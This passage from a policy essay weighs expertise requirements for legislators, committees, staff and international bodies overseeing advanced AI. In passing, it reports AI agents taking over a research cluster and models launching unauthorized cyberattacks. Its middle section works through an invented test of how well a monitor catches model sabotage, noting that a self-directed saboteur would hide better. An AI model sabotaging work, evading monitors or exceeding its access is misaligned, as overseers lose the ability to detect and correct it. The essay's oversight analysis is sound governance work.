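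Brennan replies that he is claiming only that incompetence takes away a person's authority, as when a judge dismisses a juror for incompetence. He doesn't need to show that knowledge gives anyone authority, so he avoids the first part of Estlund's objection. But someone still has to judge who is incompetent, and people will disagree about that just as much.

Estlund's objection is strong against a qualification rule for candidates, which would let the educated govern everyone else. It is weaker against a rule for committee members, who have authority because voters elected them and the chamber appointed them. A chemist on the committee has one vote, like any other member, and the chamber can overrule the committee or change the rule. Even so, Congress almost always approved what the atomic energy committee recommended, and a technically qualified AI committee could gain similar unofficial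 authority. Advisers have no power to command, so the objection applies to them only if legislators stop deciding for themselves.

### Can a diverse group beat a group of experts?

Hélène Landemore defends democracy on the ground that it makes good decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large group of people who think differently will often solve problems better than a small group of the most able. She relies partly on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, people search for the best solution to a hard problem, each using a different method. When one person gets stuck, another may improve on the answer. Under certain conditions, a group chosen at random from a large pool does better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers.

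An invented example shows the idea. A developer's safety report has ten flaws, and three legislators read it.

- An engineer finds flaws 1 to 6.
- A lawyer finds flaws 5 to 8.
- A former nurse finds flaws 8 to 10.

Together they find all ten. Three engineers with identical training would find only the first six, although each reads safety reports better than the lawyer or the nurse does.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She pointed out that the theorem's group of "best" problem-solvers consists of copies of one person, so adding members can't help it. The theorem also assumes that somebody in the pool can improve any answer except the best one, so a large enough random group reaches the best answer almost by definition. In the invented example, the result changes if the engineers differ. If the second finds flaws 3 to 8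 and the third finds flaws 1, 2 and 7 to 10, the three engineers also find all ten.

Thompson's criticism shows that the theorem can't prove that diverse groups beat experts in real legislatures. Diversity may still be useful, and Landemore's broader argument, that people with different lives notice different problems, doesn't rely on the theorem. But the benefit depends on whether someone in the group can see each flaw. If flaw 4 is a scoring rule like METR's that only a technically trained reader would notice, a lawyer, a nurse and a teacher will all miss it.

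Landemore's argument is a good reason to reject a rule that only scientists may run for office or sit on an AI committee. It supports a rule that adds a few scientists, because Congress has very few scientists and engineers and many lawyers. Expert panels need variety too, since a panel of only machine-learning researchers could overlook how a company's lawyers will read a new law.

### Amateur legislators and hired experts

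Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls members of Congress amateurs, though not as an insult. He told Transformer that legislators in a representative democracy are supposed to come from different backgrounds and represent different communities. They rarely work at the leading edge of science, so he wants Congress to hire people who know more than the average legislator, especially people who can help members "understand what they're not being told".

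Another strong argument against a rule for candidates is that a nurse or farmer knows things about how people live that a legislature of engineers would have to learn from witnesses. This fits Pallone's argument that legislators don't need personal experience of something to regulate it. Kosar's view supports qualifications for appointed advisers, since they are hired for their expertise.

Kosar's argument applies less to committees. A rule that puts two technically experienced members on an AI committee changes only where those two sit, so the legislature stays as varied as before. Kosar could reply that hired experts would do the two members' job better. They would be better at most of the preparation, but not at following up on an evasive answer.

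The effect of a committee rule depends heavily on how many seats it covers. If both chambers limited seats on their AI committees to scientists and engineers, 526 of the 541 people in Congress would be ineligible, or 97%, the same share of the population that Pakistan's degree rule excluded. Voters in most of the country could not have their own representative question an AI company. Reserving only two seats would leave the rest open to all members, but a small party might still have nobody who qualified, which is how Pakistan's rule hurt small parties.

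The majority party would also define which backgrounds qualify. A party with many doctors could gain committee seats by counting medicine as a STEM background, and one with many software executives could do so by counting experience running a technology company. No one outside the House would be likely to correct this there, because judges rarely intervene in committee assignments.

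## Which qualification requirements would suit a body overseeing advanced AI?

A legislature needs to list the tasks involved in overseeing advanced AI before it can decide which backgrounds qualify someone to do them. A computing degree helps with some of these tasks, and a member could learn to do others in a few days.

### What members need to be able to do

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Wiblin suggests questions that Congress should make AI companies answer under oath. This table lists some of them with the skill each one calls for.

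| Task | A question that tests it | Who can handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a capability test and its error range | How many tasks did the model attempt, and how wide is the margin of error? | A member after a short statistics course |
| Tell a company's claim from an independent finding | Who ran the test, and did you run others that you didn't publish? | A member after a short course |
| Follow a safety argument | What evidence do you have that it is safe to let AI do more of your AI research? | A member can spot a missing step, but judging the experiments takes a trained person |
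| Ask about security and incidents | What is the full story of the AI agents that took over an OpenAI research cluster? | A member can establish who knew what and when, but reading the logs takes a trained person |
| Spot a conflict of interest | Who pays the tester, and who can end the tester's access? | Any member who thinks to ask |

A short course would not be enough for one of Wiblin's questions. According to him, OpenAI says it has evidence that using "looped transformers" didn't reduce monitorability much. A looped transformer passes information through the same layers several times before producing the next word, so more of the model's work may happen where nobody can read it. Monitorability is how well people or software can detect what a model is doing, often by reading the reasoning it writes down.

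Suppose that the evidence was a test with 100 attempts at sabotage under the old design and 100 under the new one. (These numbers are invented.) The monitor caught 90 of the first group and 86 of the second. The approximate 95% range for the drop in the detection rate is:

(0.90 − 0.86) ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) = 0.04 ± 0.09

The monitor's performance may have changed by anywhere from 5 points better to 13 points worse. At the bad end of that range, it went from missing one attempt in ten to missing almost one in four. With 10,000 attempts of each kind, the range would shrink to between 3 and 5 points worse, and "not much" would be a fair description. A member who has taken a short course can ask how many attempts there were and understand why the number matters.

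It is harder to judge whether the sabotage attempts in a test resembled anything a model would do on its own. The developer may have told the model to commit sabotage, and a model that chose to do so would hide it better. Someone who has designed such tests will think of that quickly. Most members won't, and I doubt that a course lasting a few days would change this, so they need a trained colleague or adviser who will.

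Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

Some of this knowledge goes out of date within months. AP notes that two years earlier people knew AI mainly for simple jobs such as looking up information and making images, whereas the leading models now solve complex problems in many steps and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Knowledge of the rules goes out of date too. *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, a 2024 reference guide for policymakers, opens its table of federal policies with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded soon after he returned to office in January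 2025. Statistics and the habit of asking who paid for a test hardly date at all. A sensible course would teach those once and update members on the technology perhaps twice a year.

Members can also learn from information that other people don't have. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that regular briefings left the committee "uniquely positioned" to ask Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how the company's most advanced chips had reached China. But informed members also need access to the people they want to question. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) also records Himes's complaint that the committee's chair had kept it out of the interviews with Huang that week.

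### Four laws that set qualifications

Legislatures have written expertise rules for several appointed bodies that oversee technical work. Four of them made quite different choices:

| Body | What it does | Required expertise | Limits on ties to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Transportation Safety Board | Investigates accidents and recommends changes | At least three of five members chosen for technical qualifications and knowledge of fields such as accident reconstruction, human factors or transport safety | No profession barred |
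| US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Reviews safety at nuclear weapons sites and makes recommendations | All five members must be respected experts in nuclear safety | No job or significant financial tie with the Energy Department or its contractors |
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies | Exactly two of five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants | An accountant who chairs it must have been out of practice for at least five years |
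| Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority | Licenses fertility clinics and embryo research | At least a third of ordinary members must be doctors or people who have worked with embryos or funded such research | Those groups must make up less than half of ordinary members and can't supply the chair or deputy chair |

Only the nuclear board requires every member to be an expert. It oversees a government department with its own scientists, who could easily overwhelm a lay member with technical detail. Congress created the accounting board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. Auditors had largely policed themselves until then, so Congress wanted some accountants on the board but not a majority. Britain had a further reason for lay control, because decisions about embryos are partly moral.

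Advanced AI has all of these features: the subject is technical, the companies test their own products, and how much risk the public should accept is a moral and political matter. The British rule seems the best fit for an appointed AI body. On a 15-seat body with a lay chair and deputy, it would require five or six of the other 13 members to come from the field, which is at least a third but less than half.

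The transport board's rule is the best guide to what should count as expertise, because it lists the skills an accident investigator uses. An AI equivalent might list capability testing, computer security, incident investigation and human factors, the study of how people make mistakes with machines. A general requirement for a science degree would admit a geologist with no experience of AI evaluation.

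All these bodies are appointed, so the laws are a better model for advisers than for elected members. The bodies also have full-time staff who do most of the technical work, and rules for board members don't necessarily keep the staff independent. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. KPMG had hired people from the accounting board and received confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then revised some of their old audit work before the inspectors arrived. The limit of two accountants on the board could not have prevented this, because it applies only to board members.

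### Did financial experts improve company audit committees?

The same 2002 act provides the closest thing to a test of expertise on a committee of part-time overseers. A company's audit committee is a group of directors who check its accounts and deal with its outside auditors. Under the act, a listed company must disclose whether the committee includes at least one financial expert and, if not, why not. This is weaker than requiring an expert, but it pressures companies to find one.

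Researchers have mostly found that companies with financial expertise on their audit committees produce better accounts. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, compared 88 US companies that had to correct their published accounts in the 1990s with 88 similar companies that didn't. Companies with a financial expert on the audit committee were less likely to have had to make corrections. Agrawal and Chadha (2005) found much the same in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, comparing 159 companies that restated their earnings around 2000 with a matched group. In their study, independent directors were clearly linked to fewer restatements only if they had a background in accounting or finance.

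The type of expertise seems to matter. The SEC first proposed a narrow definition of a financial expert, centered on accounting, then widened it after companies complained to include people who had supervised finance staff, such as former chief executives. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) examined share prices in the three days around 702 appointments to audit committees before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Prices rose on average when the new member was an accounting expert, but didn't react to those who qualified only under the broader definition. The gain appeared only at companies that were already fairly well governed.

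None of these studies shows that requiring an expert causes better accounts. Honest companies may be more willing to appoint someone who can catch mistakes, and share prices reflect what investors expect rather than what the new member later did. In the best-known counterexample, Enron, an accounting professor chaired the audit committee.

I expect the effect to be smaller for AI. An accountant on an audit committee can compare a company's books with accepted accounting standards, and the committee can see almost anything it asks for. AI testing has few accepted standards, and legislators see much less. But the lesson about definitions probably applies to AI too. If a legislature reserves a seat for an expert, companies and party leaders will press for a broad definition of "expert", which may let in people who have managed a technology business but never read a safety test.

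### How many legislators could fill a reserved seat?

A committee might get a trained member without any rule. Suppose that party leaders fill 15 seats at random, and that a share t of all members has technical training. The chance that nobody on the committee is trained is:

Probability of no trained members = (1 − t)¹⁵

| Share trained | Roughly who that is | Chance of none in 15 seats | Chance of at least two |
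|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | Scientists and engineers in Congress, 2025 | 65% | 6% |
| 4% | The same, plus members who had software careers | 54% | 12% |
| 8.9% | Scientists, engineers and health professionals in Congress, 2025 | 25% | 39% |
| 14% | British MPs with a STEM degree, 2015–17, health subjects included | 10% | 64% |

Members who know about computing are more likely to ask for a seat on a committee that deals with it, so the chance of having no trained member is probably lower than random selection would suggest. But a chamber that relies on luck and members' interest could well end up with one trained member or none, and that member's training may be in an unrelated field such as dentistry.

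Reserving seats for qualified members would work only if enough members qualified. The Congressional Research Service lists eight members of the 2025–26 Congress with software careers. If they leave at the same rate as Congress as a whole, almost a quarter, about six will remain. If those six are split evenly between the parties, a rule reserving two seats for each party would require each to choose two of its three qualified members, even if some already had demanding committee jobs, disliked the work or invested heavily in AI companies.

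The real pool is a little larger, because a list of past jobs misses people who studied computing but never worked in it, such as Ted Lieu and Don Beyer. New members will add a few more. Still, a party leader choosing from so few people would find it hard to reject one for being too close to the industry.

A legislature could increase the number of qualified members by counting what they have learned in office. In November 2026, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group with more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. Counting this kind of work would roughly triple or quadruple the number of qualified members, but the rule would be easy to abuse because anyone can join a caucus. A better condition might be working on AI legislation for two years or completing a demanding course.

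### Comparing the options

Legislatures have at least six ways to bring technical knowledge into a committee or protect its independence:

| Option | Likely benefit | Supply of people | Risk of capture | Legality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reserved committee seats | Better follow-up questions | Very small in Congress | Moderate, because former industry people qualify most easily | Probably lawful as a chamber's own rule | Days, once the chamber agrees |
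| Compulsory training | Fewer basic mistakes by every member | Plenty of teachers | Low, unless companies teach it | Lawful, but hard to enforce | Weeks |
| Quota of technical staff | Much better preparation | Good, if the pay is competitive | Moderate, because staff may want industry jobs | No real obstacle | Months |
| Permanent assessment office | Careful studies and a long memory | Good | Fairly low | The US law already exists | A year or more |
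| Expert panel with a right to be heard | Warnings that the chair can't easily ignore | Few experts without industry ties | Moderate to high | Lawful | Months |
| Disclosure and cooling-off rules | Less bias, but no new knowledge | Cooling-off shrinks the pool | Lowers it | Easier for staff than for members | Days for disclosure |

These ratings are judgments. Nobody has compared the six in an experiment, and most of the evidence behind them comes from fields other than AI.

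A quota of technical staff looks like the best first step. A committee with 20 staff could require that five have tested AI models, investigated computer break-ins or done similar work. It could hire them from anywhere in the country, which avoids the worst problem with reserved seats, where two people would have to come from a pool of six. The staff couldn't question witnesses themselves at an ordinary hearing, but they could tell a member which answer to press on. The quota should cover both parties' staff. Otherwise the majority may hire all five and the minority will treat their work as partisan.

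Compulsory training would help most members a little. The House has a precedent in the workplace harassment training it has required of members in each session since 2017. A two-day course on statistics and AI testing would demand more, but would still take up little of a two-year term. Enforcement is the difficulty. KPMG's penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams, where auditors had shared answers and some had changed server settings to lower the pass mark. If professional auditors cheated, busy politicians may hand the test to an aide. It might work better to replace the exam with practice hearings, where colleagues would see if a member hadn't prepared.

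Training the whole chamber may help in a crisis. Wiblin expects many more legislators to join the debate after a shocking AI incident, and he expects the typical one to know much less about AI than those who take part now. A few experts on one committee couldn't brief them all while Congress rushed to write a law. Members who had already taken a basic course would at least understand any briefing they received.

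Reserving seats for qualified members can help with the unscripted part of a hearing, where staff can't. But where qualified members are as scarce as in Congress, a fixed rule would probably force leaders to leave a seat empty or give it to a poor candidate. A preference for qualified members would be safer. According to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), the House Democratic panel that recommends chairs weighs criteria such as merit, length of service on the committee and commitment to the party's agenda. Either party could add relevant technical experience to its criteria for committee seats without changing any law or leaving a seat empty.

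A permanent assessment office would do more in the long run, for the reasons that made the Office of Technology Assessment useful. Some of the money could instead go to testing. IFP, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. That is close to what a revived assessment office might cost. A committee would benefit from the center's results, but the center belongs to the executive branch. A committee checking whether the executive branch had missed a danger would be relying on that branch's own measurements, so it would still need someone of its own to question them.

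An expert panel is useful only if somebody has to respond to it. The law on the nuclear safety board handles this quite well. The board can't order the Energy Department to do anything, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its recommendations and give reasons for any rejection. A legislature could give an AI panel a similar right. If a majority of the panel issued a warning, the committee would have to hear from the panel within, say, 30 days or publish its reasons for refusing. The panel could then raise risks that no committee chair had thought of, but the committee would still decide what to do about them.

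Disclosure rules impose little burden, and any committee could adopt them now. Cooling-off rules are more difficult because they can exclude the most knowledgeable people. If a committee copied the five-year gap required of an accountant who chairs the accounting board, an engineer who joined its staff at the end of 2026 would have left industry by the end of 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. A gap of six months or a year before someone joins, with a ban on work that affects their old employer, seems more reasonable. The cooling-off period after they leave can be longer because the committee no longer needs their skills. Senior congressional staff already face a one-year ban on lobbying their former office, but the ban doesn't stop them from taking a job with a company they investigated.

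After the November 2026 elections, more than 50 advocacy groups proposed a different kind of test for committee chairs. They asked Democratic leaders to choose only chairs who support binding safeguards, oppose federal laws that would override stronger state rules, and refuse money from industry-backed super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*).

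Only the third condition concerns independence. The first two are policy positions, and a rule based on them would exclude anyone who, like Jay Obernolte, supports a single national standard, however well that person understands AI. Parties are entitled to choose chairs who agree with them, but agreement shouldn't count as a qualification. The third condition is hard to enforce because super PACs spend independently of candidates and can support someone who never asked for their help. A chair could still promise not to raise money for super PACs.

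### A joint select committee in Congress

Several Democrats and the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, want Congress to create a new committee on AI. The center's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a joint select committee, which would have members from both chambers and be set up for a particular purpose, often for a limited time. It focuses on the threat from automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors, and argues that this threat is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

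Senators have made similar proposals, but with less detail than a qualification rule would need. Keith (2026), in MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico asked Senate leaders in September 2026 for a committee that would hold hearings, recommend policy, coordinate the work of existing committees and bring in technical expertise. He didn't specify in his letter who should sit on it. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had made a similar request two weeks earlier. In November, John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee, and Chris Van Hollen said he thought a joint one was necessary.

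Committee leaders have reason to resist a select committee on AI, which could reduce their own authority. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from his Commerce Committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, hadn't ruled out a select panel in the House, though some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats had just reelected as their leader, hadn't taken a position.

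The two chambers could create the committee by a concurrent resolution, which Trump couldn't veto because it doesn't go to the president. It would be harder to pass in the Senate, where opponents can usually block a resolution unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Democrats will have 56.

If the committee had 16 members, eight from each chamber, reserving Senate seats for qualified members would be a mistake, because there are only 100 senators and one party might have nobody suitable. The resolution could ask leaders in both chambers to "give preference" to members with experience of computing or AI legislation, and require every member to take a short course before the first hearing. It could also fill some seats from the committees that already deal with AI, as the House does for its intelligence committee. This might weaken opposition from people like Cruz, and it would bring in members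 who receive intelligence briefings.

Most of the technical knowledge would have to come from staff. A committee on automated research would need to ask Anthropic, for example, what evidence shows that its growing use of AI to build AI is safe. Checking the answer would mean reading the experiments, and perhaps the code that ran them. Wiblin sees mounting evidence that companies may be able to automate AI research fully as early as 2027. If he is right, a new assessment office could open after the most important decisions have been made, whereas five or six technical staff, some on loan from the Government Accountability Office, could start within a few months.

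A committee devoted to a specific danger would have one advantage over the old atomic energy committee, because its purpose wouldn't include promoting the industry. Members of other committees can be tempted to do that. At the House roundtable in April 2026, Eric Burlison, one of the chairs, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). That is a fair question for a representative, but it would be better if the people responsible for checking safety didn't have to ask it.

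Qualifications alone won't make the committee productive. Earlier working groups and new committees on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. A committee that can only recommend laws will depend on the committee leaders who didn't want it. I would prioritize subpoena power over reserved seats, because an expert who can't compel a company to hand over documents has to rely on what it chooses to publish.

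In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) instead calls for a bipartisan commission with public and private members, like those Congress set up on intelligence after the Cold War and on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its members could come from anywhere in the country, so the shortage of trained legislators wouldn't limit it. In the law that created the 9/11 Commission, Congress recommended, but did not require, that the ten members be prominent citizens with deep experience in fields such as intelligence, law enforcement and aviation. An AI commission could use a firmer version of that guidance.

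Congress normally has to pass a law to create a commission with money and subpoena power, and Trump could veto that law. A commission also disbands once it has reported, so it would be better suited to a question such as what kind of agency should regulate AI than to checking each new model.

The House caucus is a third model. Its members plan to act as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions, using their contacts in industry, government and intelligence to work out the cause. This could quickly give Congress a first account of an incident. But a caucus has no power to demand documents, and if most of its contacts work for the company involved, Congress will first hear the company's version. The caucus should have at least a few independent investigators among its contacts.

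### A standing parliamentary committee

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee needs reserved seats less than Congress does. If 14% of MPs have a STEM degree, as in 2015–17, a committee of 11 chosen at random has about a 19% chance of including no one with such a degree. This committee already has an engineer as its chair. But many MPs' STEM degrees are in health or the life sciences, so the committee could still lack anyone who understands AI testing.

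A fixed quota would also be awkward because MPs elect the chair and party members elect the rest. If the winner of a ballot lacked the required experience, the Commons would have to either overturn the result or waive the rule. Instead of setting a quota, it could ask candidates to publish a short statement of their relevant experience and interests before the vote.

Select committees can already appoint specialist advisers, outside experts who help with a particular inquiry. The simplest requirement would be for every inquiry into advanced AI to have at least one adviser who has tested models and doesn't depend on a developer for income. A committee could do this within weeks. An adviser can read a company's written evidence, suggest what is missing and sit near the members during a hearing. Unlike a reserved seat, the post can go to a different person when the technology changes.

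A committee of this kind may keep most of its members for up to five years, so training them is more worthwhile than training members of a short-lived select committee. Members could take the statistics course soon after an election and a half-day update every six months. The course would also suit smaller parliaments with hardly any trained members. If 4% of members are trained, a parliament of 60 has only two or three, and they may be ministers. Several small parliaments could share one technical office, as long as each could send it questions.

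### An international body

Countries that agree on limits for advanced AI might create a body to check compliance. Its members would be appointed, so requiring scientific qualifications would not take away anyone's right to run for office, and candidates could come from any country. The difficulty is that governments usually want their own representatives to make the decisions.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, separates political and technical roles. Its statute doesn't require the diplomats and officials from 35 countries on its board to be scientists, but it makes technical competence a main consideration in hiring staff, including inspectors. An AI body could do the same, with political delegates who vote on how to respond to a violation and technical staff who decide whether the evidence shows one. The delegates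 would need the short course, and the inspectors would need to be able to do technical AI work themselves.

If the body also had an expert board between the two, the British embryology rule would be a good starting point. At least a third of members should have tested or built advanced models, and fewer than half should have recent ties to developers. A limit on members from any one country, like the UN panel's, would protect against capture by governments. The most capable models come from a few countries, whose governments may care as much about protecting their companies as the companies do. Governments can also keep out people they don't want. The usual nuclear inspection agreements allow a country to object to a particular inspector, and an AI agreement would probably need to limit how often a country could do that.

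An international body would be by far the slowest of the three to set up. The UN took about six months after creating its AI panel to appoint the 40 members, who only write reports, and a body with inspection powers would first need a treaty. Governments could use that time to train inspectors at their national testing institutes, since few people today are both able to examine an advanced model and financially independent of the company that made it.
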